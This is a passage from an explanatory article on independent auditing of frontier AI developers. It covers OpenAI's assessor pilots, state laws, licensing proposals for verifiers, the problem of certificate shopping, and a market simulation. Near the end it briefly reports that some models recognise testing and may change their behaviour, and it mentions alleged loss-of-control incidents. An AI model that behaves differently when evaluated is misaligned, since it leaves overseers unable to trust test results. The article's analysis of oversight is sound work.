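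Altman had promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce says its access is not comparable to that. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, where employees discuss their work. thezvi objects that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Mother Jones, whose parent organization has sued OpenAI, argues that a truly independent investigation would not let the company decide so much of what assessors examine.

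OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It also said assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. The pilots give outsiders access to training records and unreleased models that few had before. But OpenAI picked all four assessors and can decide whether to invite them back.

### Laws and accords

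Executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and NVIDIA signed the White House accord of 29 September, which commits its signatories to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". The one-page accord is voluntary, although President Trump called it "morally binding". OpenAI presents its November pilots as partly a response to the accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

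Illinois has gone further with SB 315, signed in July, which will require developers of the most advanced models to commission independent compliance audits and publish summaries if their annual revenue exceeds $500 million. The requirement takes effect on 1 January 2028, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). Each developer will commission its own audit, as factories in Gujarat once did.

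California's governor signed two laws in September 2026. SB 813 sets up standards for *independent verification organizations*, private bodies that would check AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors. Customers can use a registry to identify auditors, but to judge how good an auditor is, they would also need a record of its past findings and what later became of them.

The governor also asked a group of experts to report in November on questions including whether the state should require companies to embed evaluators and whether it should define what counts as an adequate audit. A legal definition would make it harder for a company to pass off a token test as an audit. But Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, warned in Jefferson Public Radio's report that organizations tend to do the minimum when they carry out an assessment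 only to satisfy the law.

In Europe, the AI Act recommends but does not require that large developers use outside evaluators, according to NPR. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) notes that the Code of Practice accompanying the act requires an independent assessment in some situations. Companies choose whether to sign the code.

Koivula and Tlaie also propose taking the selection and payment of assessors away from the companies. Leading AI companies would each pay about 0.05 percent of their capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million, into a common fund. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, choose and pay the assessors, and rotate them after a set period. This would stop a company from rewarding a lenient assessor directly. The companies would still supply most of the money, though, and might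 cut it after an unwelcome report.

### Should governments license private verifiers?

Andrew Freedman, who heads the policy nonprofit Fathom, wants governments to license independent verification organizations. Each government would set the safety outcomes that AI systems must achieve, and the licensed organizations would test whether a system meets them. Developers could choose to take part, and a certificate would partly protect them from some kinds of liability. An organization that failed to ensure the required outcomes could lose its license.

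Freedman argues that this would separate technical facts from political decisions. He also told CNBC that without government oversight, evaluators could come to depend on big AI companies for revenue and start "rubber-stamping stuff". The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in July, includes such organizations. Fathom helped draft some of the bill's language.

Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Jack Clark of Anthropic made a similar proposal in 2023 and have recently updated it. Their private regulators could also impose meaningful penalties on developers. Such penalties matter because a verifier that can only refuse a certificate loses a paying client when it does so.

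Scholl's *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* compares the AI verifiers in these proposals to the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid the agencies to rate packages of loans. If one agency would not give the top rating, the bank could go to another. The agencies had government certification, as the AI verifiers would. But a strict agency lost business at once, while the penalties for bad ratings came years later and never threatened an agency's survival.

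Letting developers shop for a certificate makes certification less reliable, even if the verifiers are honest and none lowers its standards. Suppose three verifiers each have a 10 percent chance of wrongly certifying an unsafe model, and their errors are independent. A developer that can go from one to the next until it gets a certificate has a 27 percent chance of success (1 − 0.9^3), compared with 10 percent if it had to accept the first verifier's decision.

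Random assignment would prevent this kind of shopping. Scholl objects that it would also remove the competition that is supposed to make verifiers improve their methods. But verifiers could compete for something other than clients, such as the accuracy bonuses that Gujarat's randomly assigned auditors could earn.

Finding a backcheck for AI safety is the harder problem. A college in Gujarat could measure the same chimney again within days, but nobody can quickly check whether a model will cause a disaster next year. Models with planted faults, like those in AuditBench, could supply known answers for some of an evaluator's work, but only for the kinds of faults somebody thought to plant.

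The liability protection could also make mistakes harder to discover. Lawsuits can expose evidence that a certificate was wrong, and certified developers would have less to fear from them.

### A simulated conflict of interest

Dave and colleagues used their simulated AI market to study an evaluator that earns money from the companies it evaluates. Developers can pay to submit up to ten entries per round and keep the best score. Paying also gives them early information about how new benchmarks weight different abilities.

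The researchers ran the simulation twice, once with fixed rules making the developers' decisions and once with language models making them. They compared each with a version in which the evaluator did not sell these services.

| | Decisions by fixed rules | Decisions by language models |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 30 | 2 |
| Change in market concentration | +0.041 | −0.029 |

The concentration measure is the sum of the companies' squared market shares, so it is highest when one company has the whole market. The two versions gave opposite results, and neither result is firmly established. Chance alone would produce a difference as large as the first about one time in five, and the second is an average of two runs.

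In both language-model runs, the gap between published scores and what customers got from the models widened slightly, by 0.011 and 0.008. One would expect the gap to widen when developers can publish the best of several tries. But the researchers chose a strong version of early access so that its effect would stand out from the noise, and removed the usual delay in reporting scores, so the size of the effect can't be used to estimate its size in real markets.

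The simulation also has only one evaluator, so it can't show developers shopping among several. It doesn't include track records that affect how much others trust an evaluator's scores, so it can't test whether publishing such records would discourage an evaluator from favoring its clients.

### Checking rulings against later events

Critics could rescore Finley's tornado forecasts because he had published his counts and the weather showed whether each forecast was right. A comparable record for an AI evaluator would list each ruling, its date, the behavior predicted, and what the model later did. It is unclear whether any AI evaluator keeps one. Evaluation Cards record who reported a score but not whether later events confirmed it. Transluce's terms provide for a detailed report on its methods and working conditions, but not for anyone to score its conclusions afterwards.

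Some evaluations could be checked against later events. ITPro reports that California has sued OpenAI, and that the state's attorney general alleges the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. If a court or an independent investigator confirmed the details, someone could compare them with what evaluators had previously concluded about the same models.

Incidents would reveal only some of an evaluator's mistakes. If a company withholds a model after a warning, nobody will learn whether the warning was justified, just as nobody learns whether a jailed defendant would have returned for trial. If the company instead fixes the fault and releases the model, the absence of an incident doesn't show that the warning was wrong.

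The evaluator would also have to state in advance what its ruling covers. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, told NPR that it is very hard to know whether results apply outside the settings tested. Some models recognize when they are being tested and may change their behavior. An evaluator could therefore be right about how a model behaved in the test but wrong about how it will behave in use. If the ruling said only that the model had passed, the evaluator could later say it had meant the test or actual use, whichever made the ruling correct.

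OpenAI and Transluce plan to run a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027. They plan to include information on how test results affect OpenAI's decisions to release models, according to the announcement quoted by thezvi. Transluce could use the second assessment to revisit its first conclusions, but it would then be grading its own work.
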